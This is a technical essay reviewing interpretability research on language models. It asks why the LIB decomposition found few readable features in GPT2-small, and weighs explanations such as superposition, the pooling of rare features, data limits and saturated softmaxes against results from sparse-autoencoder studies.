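Language models represent numbers with waves. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) was an early report of this, based mainly on a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises the result: the MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic, such as working out whether the answer is even.

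Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They ran GPT-J, the one they examined most closely, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and took a Fourier transform of the activations across the numbers. It had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They combined the two patterns into a generalised helix,

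$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^\top ,$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and fitted the matrix $C$ to the activations on the first number in prompts of the form "a+b=".

To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave it a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation on that number with the helix's value for the right one. They then measured how much this raised the right answer's score. For comparison, they inserted the whole correct activation, or only its first nine principal components to match the helix's number of dimensions. The table shows the rise at the best layer for each method.

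| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

On addition, the helix achieved 86 per cent of the full effect and PCA achieved 73 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. PCA did better than the helix on three of the six tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model may also represent numbers in ways the helix leaves out. PCA's good scores show that its components can capture much of what a language model uses when the inputs are all numbers in arithmetic prompts.

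Fourier peaks are weaker evidence than these interventions. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system trained on ordinary language, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The same peaks can also appear whether or not the last digit can be read off. For example, suppose we represent the number $n = 10m + r$, where $r$ is its last digit, by the single value $r + Bm$. The peaks at period 10 and its harmonics depend only on how the average value differs between last digits, so $B$ doesn't affect them. The value is the last digit when $B = 0$, but when $B = 1$ the numbers 1 and 10 both have the value 1, so we can't read off the last digit.

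Fu and colleagues found this difference in trained networks. They tested how well a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A 300-million-parameter transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance after training on the same text, although its embeddings had a stronger peak at period 10.

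Their arithmetic experiments also show how much the modulus helps. When they trained transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, each number was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The representations varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and linear classifiers trained to recover remainders stayed near chance. When they used numbers of up to nine digits, split into blocks of three, each block of the answer was a sum that wrapped around at 1,000. The networks then consistently learned waves from which linear classifiers could recover remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. So even a simple arithmetic task may not produce neat circles unless it involves a modulus.

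### Does pooling all text hide the features?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT2-small represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century as circles. LIB had found little in the same model that people could name. The researchers took sparse autoencoders trained on each layer and grouped similar autoencoder directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. The second and third components usually showed the circle, while the first measured how strongly the group was active. PCA could therefore show the weekday circle after the autoencoder grouping had separated it from the rest of the activations.

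It is less clear that GPT2-small uses these circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 correctly, and guessing among the days would get 7. The causal evidence comes from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 correctly. Engels and colleagues moved the activation on the day's name to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing the top five principal components.

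A circle can also arise without arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They prove that simple word embeddings learned from such counts have cosine and sine waves as their principal components. This is close to what happens in modular addition, but the result holds for PCA on the twelve month names, not on a whole vocabulary.

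Ordinary text blurs the pattern even if we look only at weekday names. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took nearly 50,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday and projected Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the last token onto the weekday plane. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. They then put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. About seven-eighths of the variance within each day had therefore come from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together.

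We can use these figures to estimate what happens when weekdays are rare in the data. Suppose that one token in 2,000 is a weekday, and that context scatters all other tokens in the weekday plane as widely as it scatters weekdays, by about 0.61 of the radius. If the radius is 1, context contributes a variance of about 0.37, while the differences between weekdays contribute 0.0005. These differences then account for about 0.1 per cent of the variance in the plane, so PCA, which ranks axes by variance, would not favour axes that display them.

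LIB's Jacobian step has the same weakness, because $M$ is also an average over all tokens. At this rate, the 512,000 tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues used for GPT2-small's Jacobians would include about 256 weekdays. A direction that affected the next layer only on those weekday tokens would need a squared effect about 2,000 times as large on them to rank alongside a direction that affected it on every token.

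This also fits LIB's success with the positional directions in GPT2-small, since every token has a position. In this respect, position is more like the waves in modular addition than like weekdays.

But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse autoencoders found the weekday directions in GPT2-small without being limited to weekday text. ICA also produced mostly nameable directions from pooled activations of the same model. Both methods favour directions that are strongly active on few tokens, whereas PCA and LIB average squares over all tokens, which makes rare features look unimportant. The pooled data still contain the features, but LIB's two averages are a poor way to find them. No one has reported looking for the weekday plane in LIB's axes, so a few of them may still capture it.

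### What a toy result can establish

A toy task tests whether a method recovers structure that meets its assumptions. If LIB had failed on modular addition, where a few always-active features fit easily into the available dimensions, there would have been little reason to try it on GPT2-small. Its success there ruled out some mistakes in the theory and the code.

Passing the modular addition test could not show that language models meet the same assumptions. If LIB had a 90% chance of passing whether language models had no more features than dimensions or far more, a pass would not change the odds between the two cases.

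Findings about the algorithm don't automatically transfer to language models either. A network trained on addition mod 113 uses waves that repeat every 113 numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B counts months using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the period of 12 we might expect from the smaller network. To work out six months after August, it uses these waves to add 6 and 8, then converts the result, 14, to February.

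They located the relevant subspaces by training on labelled prompts, then copied activations between tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from questions about months into sums produced the predicted number (or that number plus 100) in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Just 28 neurons in one MLP layer did most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

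This model also has a month circle on the token that names the month, but at the position where the model produces its answer, a clear circle appears only several layers after the addition. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because editing the circle on the month's name changes the input month, whatever method the model then uses to add. The toy network was a good guide to the kind of feature, waves, but not to their periods or to the steps of the calculation.

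A harder toy task would include features that are rare, correlated or more numerous than the space's dimensions, since these are the difficulties that matter in language. Researchers could also test the methods on a real model by using the weekday circle in GPT2-small. They already know roughly where the circle is, so they could measure how many LIB axes and how many principal components it takes to capture the circle's plane.

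## Is the cause that language models have more features than dimensions?

LIB assumes that a layer's features are directions and that the layer has no more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate in their conclusion that this assumption is wrong for language models, and that this is why LIB didn't find interpretable, sparsely interacting features. Lucius Bushnaq gave the same explanation in a comment under Apollo Research's announcement, where his best guess was that "sparse, overcomplete representations really are a thing".

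The team had left superposition out of LIB for simplicity and to keep their bet independent of other researchers' bets.

If Bushnaq is right, the theory behind LIB seems to conflict with superposition. According to the theory, a trained network uses fewer independent weights than it has, whereas superposition means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A reader of the announcement replied that both can be true, but only if the network fits its data in a special and perhaps fragile way.

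### Three features in a plane

A small invented example shows what superposition does to LIB. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions but holds three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0),\qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each input activates exactly one feature, with strength 1, and each feature is active a third of the time. The next layer has three ReLU neurons, and neuron $i$ computes $y_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$. When feature 1 is active, the first neuron receives 1 and outputs 1, while the other two receive −1/2 and output 0. The other features work the same way, so the neurons' outputs distinguish all three perfectly.

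The activations average to zero, and their covariance matrix is

$$S = \tfrac13\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + w_3w_3^\top\right) = \tfrac12 I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axis.

The Jacobians don't break the tie. On any one input, only the active feature's neuron responds, so the Jacobian has a single non-zero row, $w_i^\top$. Pooling over inputs gives

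$$M = \tfrac13\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top + w_3w_3^\top\right) = \tfrac12 I .$$

Whitening the activations first would change the factor from a half to a quarter, but $M$ would still be a multiple of the identity. By LIB's criteria, every pair of perpendicular axes is as good as any other.

Breaking the tie doesn't help much, because no rule for choosing two axes can give three features an axis each. Suppose feature 1 is active on half of the inputs and the other two on a quarter each. PCA and LIB both choose the axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first axis lines up with feature 1. The second has the value 0.87 when feature 2 is active and −0.87 when feature 3 is active, so its two ends correspond to unrelated concepts. Direction 109 in GPT2-small looked somewhat like this, with names beginning with H at one end and "cos" at the other.

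Superposition also makes the interaction graph denser. If the nodes are the three features, the graph has three edges, because each feature affects one neuron. If the nodes are two perpendicular axes, the graph has at least five, because at most one feature direction can line up with an axis.

The Jacobians do contain the missing information. For a single input, the Jacobian points exactly at the active feature. The average Jacobian is

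$$\bar J = \tfrac13 \begin{pmatrix} w_1^\top \\ w_2^\top \\ w_3^\top \end{pmatrix},$$

and its rows still point along all three features. Its two singular values are equal, so its right singular vectors are as arbitrary as the principal components. The rows are only useful because each output neuron stands for one thing, since rotating the outputs would mix the rows together. The Jacobian lens reads rows of this kind, with vocabulary tokens as the outputs.

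The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose 15,000 equally strong features are active independently and have random directions in a 768-dimensional space. A standard result on random matrices implies that the variances along the principal components range only from about 0.6 to 1.5 times their average. Each component mixes thousands of features, and a single feature rarely contributes more than about a thousandth of the component's variance. In a real model, some features are much stronger than others and can dominate a component, as position seems to do in GPT2-small.

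So superposition would produce LIB's results in GPT2-small: a few readable directions at the top, unreadable ones below, and a dense graph. Other causes, such as the pooling of rare features with everything else, would produce much the same. A better test is to drop the basis assumption, keep LIB's aims, and see what improves.

### Relevance without a basis

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method. Apollo Research published it in May 2024, the same month as LIB, and tested it on the same two language models. Like LIB, it addresses the concern that a method based only on activations may describe variation the model doesn't use. A standard SAE has this weakness because it is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the details matter later in the model.

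Their end-to-end SAE instead aims to preserve the model's output. During training, the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the original activation, and the rest of the model runs as usual with its weights frozen. The SAE minimises

$$\text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\, \lVert c \rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ holds the model's original output probabilities, $\hat y$ holds the probabilities with the SAE inserted, KL measures the difference between them, and $c$ holds the feature activations. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with weight $\phi$.

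One risk is that the SAE produces the right output in a way the original model never would. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an extra penalty for changing the activations in later layers. They compared three SAEs from the same layer of GPT2-small:

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Features in use | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
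| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer penalty | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end versions needed at most about half as many active features as the standard SAE for a similar loss. Giving the standard SAE more directions or twice as much data didn't noticeably improve it. However, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. It brought a similar improvement on TinyStories-1M, where Braun and colleagues ran fewer analyses.

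Without the extra penalty, the activations in later layers strayed far from their original values, and two training runs with different random seeds produced quite different features. With it, the later activations stayed about as close to their original values as they did with a standard SAE, and the two runs produced largely the same features. Evidently, many overcomplete sets of features can produce the same output, so preserving the output isn't enough to identify the features a model uses.

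End-to-end training improved interpretability less. In automated tests, the version with the extra penalty scored the same as a standard SAE with a similar number of active features. It scored higher in two of the three layers tested when Braun and colleagues matched the SAEs by loss instead. Information about later layers therefore mainly shortened the description. LIB's Jacobian step had a comparable effect in the small networks, where it removed irrelevant directions but didn't consistently make the remaining ones easier to name.

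This comparison gives some support to the explanation that language models have more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues found SAE features easier to interpret than LIB's, although standard SAEs use no information about later layers. Missing information about later layers is therefore unlikely to be why LIB lacks interpretable directions. The cause could still be the limit on the number of directions, or something else that SAEs do differently.

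### Sparse interactions without a basis

LIB also aimed for sparse interactions between layers, and Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, pursued this aim with overcomplete sets. A Jacobian SAE is a pair of SAEs, one on the input $x$ of an MLP layer and one on its output $y$. Farnik and colleagues trained the two together to minimise

$$\text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

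where MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction and $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the training favours sparse interactions.

Both SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to zero. With $k = 32$, at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries of the Jacobian can be non-zero for any token. The full matrix would have about a billion entries if each SAE had 32,000 features. Computing only the entries that can be non-zero kept training a pair to 72 minutes in one test, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

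The penalty adds up absolute values, whereas LIB uses squares. If an output depends on one input with derivative 1, rotating the input axes by 45 degrees replaces the row $(1, 0)$ with $(0.71, 0.71)$. The squares add up to 1 either way, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on absolute values is therefore lower for the sparser description even when the sum of squares is the same for both.

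Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The Jacobians had far fewer large entries than those of ordinary SAEs. The largest entries stayed about the same size, so the penalty had not simply shrunk every entry. For the 410-million-parameter model, the best trade-off was near $\lambda = 0.5$, where the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary ones. Above $\lambda = 1$, all the quality measures got worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why nearly all the damage was in the output SAE. Automated interpretability scores were similar to those of ordinary SAEs.

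One of the strongest connections in that model joins an input feature and an output feature that both respond to the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" before "'t". The researchers found strongly connected pairs like this one generally interpretable, but left a proper study of them for later.

As a control, they repeated the training on transformers with random weights. The Jacobians of trained models were much sparser than those of random ones, and the Jacobian penalty made a bigger difference in trained models. This control is useful because Heap and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary SAEs get about the same interpretability scores on random transformers as on trained ones. Sparse interactions therefore seem to depend on something the model has learned, as LIB's theory proposed.

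A sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse computation, because it measures the effects of small changes, and large changes can have other effects. Farnik and colleagues tested larger changes by subtracting 1 from input features, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of cases, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount that the Jacobian predicted.

Their check covered pairs of features that were both already active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) looked at features that switch on or off, using TopK SAEs one transformer block apart. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next SAE in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When this happened, the features that switched accounted for about three-quarters or more of the squared change. A Jacobian misses these effects because it is computed with the set of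 active features held fixed.

Li corrected for this by using the Jacobian to predict every feature's new score and then choosing the top $k$ again. In one pair of SAEs, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the corrected features gave worse predictions of how the model's output would change on a grammar task. With an SAE that has no top-$k$ rule, features crossing zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's cutoff and not from the language model. TopK SAEs thus introduce a problem that LIB, which has no such cutoff, avoids.

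### How much sparser are the interactions?

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for pairs of SAEs that is closely based on LIB's edge-ablation test. Stefan Heimersheim, one of LIB's authors, mentored the team. Both tests rank edges by integrated gradients and remove the weakest first. SCALAR measures how far the model's output moves at each stage and adds up the result over the whole range, which avoids LIB's arbitrary limit on the rise in loss. A lower score is better.

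On a 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5 per cent better than ordinary TopK SAEs over the four MLP layers combined. They did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. The first layer hardly affected the total, and Fillingham and colleagues suspect they tuned the penalty badly there. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention.

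An improvement of 8.5 per cent is modest for a method built to make interactions sparse. But the model was tiny, and the improvement might be greater in larger models.

Fillingham and colleagues also proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each layer can reuse the features of earlier layers. They report a 63 per cent improvement in relative sparsity across transformer blocks. The relative score is the absolute score divided by the number of possible edges, which grows when features are reused. Across the last block, a Staircase pair has 20 times as many possible edges as an ordinary pair, so its relative score was 89 per cent better even though its absolute score was 2.26 times as high (lower is better). Over all the transformer blocks, the absolute scores were 29 per cent worse, but across MLP blocks they improved by 19 per cent.

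Overcomplete sets haven't clearly produced the simple graphs that LIB was meant to find. Features in ordinary SAEs don't interact sparsely, and methods designed to fix this have had mixed results. This suggests that the limit on the number of directions may not be the only obstacle.

### Counting features with an SAE

The number of directions in an SAE depends on how many its designers allow and on what its training rewards. An SAE with 15,000 useful directions in a 768-dimensional space therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has more features than dimensions.

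Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 directions, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added directions from larger SAEs to smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some directions improved reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented. These had to replace existing directions rather than be added to them.

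The first group shows that 768 directions, as many as the space has dimensions, are too few for a good sparse description, but not that the model has more than 768 features. Even the SAE with 768 directions was missing something. However, an SAE can use only a few of its directions at a time, and its weights can't be negative. Without those restrictions, a basis of 768 directions describes every activation perfectly.

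Some directions in the larger SAEs resembled several directions in a smaller one. This might happen because the sparsity penalty favours directions that combine features. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might use six directions, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The penalty favours the nine, although the model has only six features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, an SAE could use 10,000 directions for 200 features. This could make a model seem to have far more features than its 768 dimensions, even though its features fit easily into them.

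Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a direction for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

SAEs don't always learn combinations instead of separate features. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, representing the combinations takes nine active directions, while representing the features separately takes only six. But the colour and shape example still shows that we can't determine how many features a model has from an SAE's size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, explicitly states a similar condition, that SAEs should recover the underlying features if networks truly employ superposition.

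Good scores are weak evidence too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On real activations, they compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they constrained either the directions or the activation patterns to random values. The constrained versions scored about as well as the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classification (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

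If partly random SAEs are nearly as readable as trained ones, the readability of SAEs doesn't show that they have found the model's features. Some of their advantage over LIB may come simply from having many directions, each active on few tokens.

### Structure that the model doesn't use

A 2025 post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, criticises both SAEs and PCA. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the data, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. An SAE trained on its activations may find the curve, even though the network does not use it.

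Even when the model uses the structure, the SAE may divide it differently than the model does. In the post's hypothetical example, an SAE splits a curve in ten dimensions into 500 short segments, while the model uses 100 directions, placed more densely where precision matters. The activations alone would not reveal which directions the model uses.

Features that always occur together cause a related problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that learns only by reconstructing the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If two features with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are always equally active, the activations show only $w_1 + w_2$. Jacobians could help because later neurons may respond to the two directions separately. LIB would still miss the distinction, because its PCA step removes $w_1 - w_2$, along which the activations never vary.

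Some readers thought the post's title was too strong. One argued that if an SAE finds "red square" where the model uses "red" and "square", we still learn which concepts are present and can work out the rest from later layers. The reply was that the same defence would work for individual neurons, since they also contain all the information. Working out the model's features from its later computations is what a decomposition is supposed to do. The reply seems right if the goal is to reverse-engineer the model, but someone who only wants to know which topics a model represents can still use an SAE that divides the features wrongly.

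The post recommends using information about later computation, and it lists end-to-end SAEs and joint PCA of activations and gradients as methods that do. LIB is similar to joint PCA, so it already used this information, while ordinary SAEs provide more directions than dimensions. End-to-end and Jacobian SAEs are meant to do both, but in the comments the post's authors doubted that current versions of such methods solve all the problems they had described. They were more interested in decomposing the weights directly, which Bushnaq and colleagues later did.

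### Curves and regions

LIB could also have failed because some features are not single directions. Bushnaq and colleagues questioned the assumption that features are linear and don't outnumber the dimensions, and either part of that assumption could be wrong without the other.

The position helix in GPT2-small is an example, because it uses several dimensions for a single quantity. LIB described it with four readable directions. According to the Apollo Research post, an SAE trained on the model's first residual-stream layer instead produces many features for different parts of the curve.

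A circle of radius 1 is a simpler case. Two axes describe every point on it exactly. An SAE that uses one of $n$ evenly spaced directions at a time has a maximum error of $\sin(\pi/n)$, which is 0.43 for 7 directions and 0.06 for 50. To keep the error below 0.01, it needs 315 directions. The number of directions depends on the precision we require, so it doesn't measure how many features there are.

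For curves, a basis can therefore be better than an overcomplete set, provided we read its axes together. But if a language model contained many curves, they would also have to share dimensions, and a single basis would mix them as it mixes directions. Local-region models give each part of the activation space its own axes, so they don't need one set for the whole space.

### More directions or a different objective?

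An SAE differs from LIB in more than its number of directions. It is also trained to find directions that are rarely active, doesn't allow negative activations, allows its features to be correlated, and learns by gradient descent instead of computing eigenvectors. Any of these differences could make its features easier to interpret, so its success doesn't prove that LIB had too few directions.

Two earlier studies used a small number of directions but a different objective. Liu and Han's annotators could name most of the ICA components they examined in GPT-2 Small, and Cunningham and colleagues' small SAEs scored about as well as their larger ones. A small set of directions can therefore be interpretable, even in GPT-2 Small, where LIB failed.

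This is compatible with superposition. Suppose that 37 features of strength 1 are active on each token, with random directions in a 768-dimensional space. An axis that points along one feature has a value of about 1 when that feature is active, and the other features add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{37/768} = 0.22$. The axis's highest values therefore come mostly from tokens where the feature is active, which makes the axis easy to name. A well-chosen basis could have hundreds of axes like this and leave the other features without one.

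PCA is unlikely to find such an axis. If the feature is active on one token in 1,000, it contributes a variance of about 0.001, while the noise contributes 0.048. As with the weekdays in ordinary text, PCA misses the rare feature because it averages over all tokens. LIB's pooled Jacobians probably miss it for the same reason, but ICA can still find it.

Superposition can explain why no basis would capture everything in a language model, but to explain why so few of LIB's axes were readable, we also need the fact that LIB chooses its axes by averaging squares. The two problems are hard to separate in the plane with three features because there are so few dimensions. In GPT2-small, researchers could separate them by asking people to label LIB's axes and the directions of Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE without telling them which was which. Both sets have about 768 directions, so a large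 difference in readability would point to LIB's objective as the cause. If both sets were hard to read and only the larger SAEs had readable directions, superposition would look like a much stronger explanation.

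## Do scale, distributed computation, the number of interactions or nonlinearity explain the gap?

GPT2-small may differ from the small networks in ways other than storing more features than dimensions. It has hundreds of times as many parameters, its Jacobian step used little data for its width, and it can spread a computation over 12 layers. Any of these differences could have hurt LIB even if a basis had an axis for every feature. TinyStories-1M helps separate them because it also predicts text but is close in size to the small networks.

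### Size

Bushnaq and colleagues give the layer sizes of the two small networks, from which we can work out the parameter counts. In the modular addition transformer, the four attention matrices total 65,536 weights and the two MLP matrices total 131,072. The embedding and output matrices bring the total to about 225,000. The image classifier has about 190,000 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer, which connects 3,072 pixel values to 60 neurons.

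| | Modular addition | Image classifier | TinyStories-1M | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 225,000 | about 190,000 | 1 million | 85 million |
| Depth | 1 block | 2 hidden layers | 8 blocks | 12 blocks |
| Width | 128 | 60 | 64 | 768 |
| Possible edges between two layers of that width | 16,384 | 3,600 | 4,096 | 589,824 |

TinyStories-1M is only about five times as large as the small networks, and the difference may be even smaller. The figure of 85 million for GPT2-small matches its attention and MLP weights without the token embeddings. If TinyStories-1M has MLPs four times as wide as its residual stream, as GPT-2 does, the same count gives it about 390,000 weights, twice the modular addition network's 197,000.

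TinyStories-1M is also half as wide as the modular addition network. If size were the main obstacle, LIB should have worked nearly as well on this model as on the small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the results on TinyStories-1M as similar to or better than those on GPT2-small, but they discuss individual directions only for GPT2-small. The evidence that size isn't the main obstacle is therefore stronger for the interaction graph than for the interpretability of individual directions.

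Depth is harder to rule out, since TinyStories-1M has eight blocks and the modular addition network has one. But the task also changed, from modular addition, which suited LIB unusually well, to modeling ordinary sentences.

To separate the effect of size from that of the task, researchers could train modular addition networks with 12 blocks and a width of 768. If LIB still found single-frequency directions and a sparse graph, greater width and depth would not be enough to make it fail. Researchers could also run LIB on a language model as small as the modular addition network, such as the 216,000-parameter Shakespeare transformer that Fillingham and colleagues used to compare sparse autoencoders. If LIB failed there, size could not be the main cause. If it succeeded, researchers could test it on a series of larger models trained on the same text to find where it stops working.

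### Data for the Jacobians

TinyStories-1M also had much more data relative to its width, which may help explain LIB's clearer gain there. The Jacobian step used about 156,000 tokens per residual-stream dimension for TinyStories-1M, but only about 670 for GPT2-small.

A low ratio of inputs to dimensions is not a problem by itself. The modular addition networks had only 30 sums per dimension, but every sum used the same few frequencies. In ordinary text, many features are rare, so 500 passages may contain few examples of them.

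We can estimate how much sampling error would disturb the axes. If a quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero, the average of its square over $n$ independent samples has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. For GPT2-small's 512,000 tokens, this would be 0.2 per cent if the tokens were independent. They are not, because tokens from one passage share a topic and a style. If each passage counted as a single sample, the error would be 6 per cent.

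If the eigenvalues of $M$, LIB's pooled Jacobian matrix, are as closely spaced as the variances in the earlier PCA estimate, neighbouring eigenvalues differ by about 0.9 per cent. An error of 0.2 per cent would then leave most axes roughly in place, but an error of 6 per cent would mix each axis with many of its neighbours. The true error lies between these two values, so too little data may have made some of LIB's axes in GPT2-small inaccurate.

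A shortage of data probably isn't the main explanation for the gap. PCA used a hundred times as many tokens as LIB, and its directions were no easier to interpret. LIB also found no modules in TinyStories-1M, which had far more data relative to its width.

Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try more data because they expected GPT2-small's graph to remain too dense. This is a good argument about the graph, but it doesn't show that the axes would remain hard to interpret. With more data, an axis could become clear enough for someone to name even if the graph kept tens of thousands of edges.

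One check that needs little compute would be to calculate the basis twice, from two separate sets of 500 passages. Any axis that differed greatly between the two would reflect the sample more than the model. Matching the 10 million tokens used for TinyStories-1M would take more compute, about 470 GPU-hours at the rate of the original run.

### Switches that derivatives miss

Jacobians describe the effects of small changes. If part of a network works like a switch, a small change may do almost nothing while a large one transforms the output. A reader of Apollo Research's announcement, who had considered a similar method and dropped it for this reason, wondered whether saturated softmaxes had contributed to LIB's failure.

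In attention, a softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. It is saturated when one weight is very close to 1. Suppose that a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by $z$. The weight on the first token and its slope are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

At $z = 10$, the slope is about 0.000045, so we would predict that lowering $z$ by 20 reduces the weight by 0.0009. In fact the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the head reads from the other token instead.

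Lucius Bushnaq replied that he doubted this was the cause. He had evaluated gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation, and the results were qualitatively similar. That check can detect a switch because, in the example, the average slope between $z = 0$ and $z = 10$ is 0.05, more than a thousand times the slope at the endpoint. He gave no numbers, so we can't tell how similar the results were.

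He also pointed out that a saturated softmax makes a network insensitive to small changes. Two nodes that always communicate through one can exchange at most one bit of information, though he acknowledged that this bit can be very important. This limits how much information LIB could miss, but LIB could still miss the important bit, because a direction that controls a switch could get a small eigenvalue.

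Pooling over many inputs gives some protection, since a switch need not be saturated on every input. Suppose that $z$ is near 0 on 1 per cent of tokens, where the slope is 0.25, and far from 0 on the rest. The root mean square slope is then $\sqrt{0.01} \times 0.25 = 0.025$. Moving $z$ from 10 to −10 changes the weight by about 0.05 per unit on average. LIB would therefore underestimate this direction's effect by half, but would not overlook it.

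Saturation could also have made the interaction graph look too dense. LIB's edge weights come from a single gradient at the actual activation, so an edge that works as a switch could get a very small weight. The ablation test would then remove it early and stop too soon. PCA's graph would have the same problem, so the error could inflate both edge counts and hide an advantage of LIB.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues treat saturation as a known weakness of gradient-based measures, because gradients through a saturated softmax tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier part of the network. This is compatible with Bushnaq's doubt that saturation caused LIB's failure, since the bias may be too small to explain it.

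The same difficulty could arise outside attention if activations sit on plateaus, where the output hardly changes until the activation has moved some distance. One could test this directly by moving GPT2-small's activations along each LIB axis by one, two and five standard deviations, and comparing the changes in later layers with the Jacobian's predictions. If the axes kept roughly the same order of importance, nonlinearity would be an unlikely cause.

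### How far local gradients can be trusted

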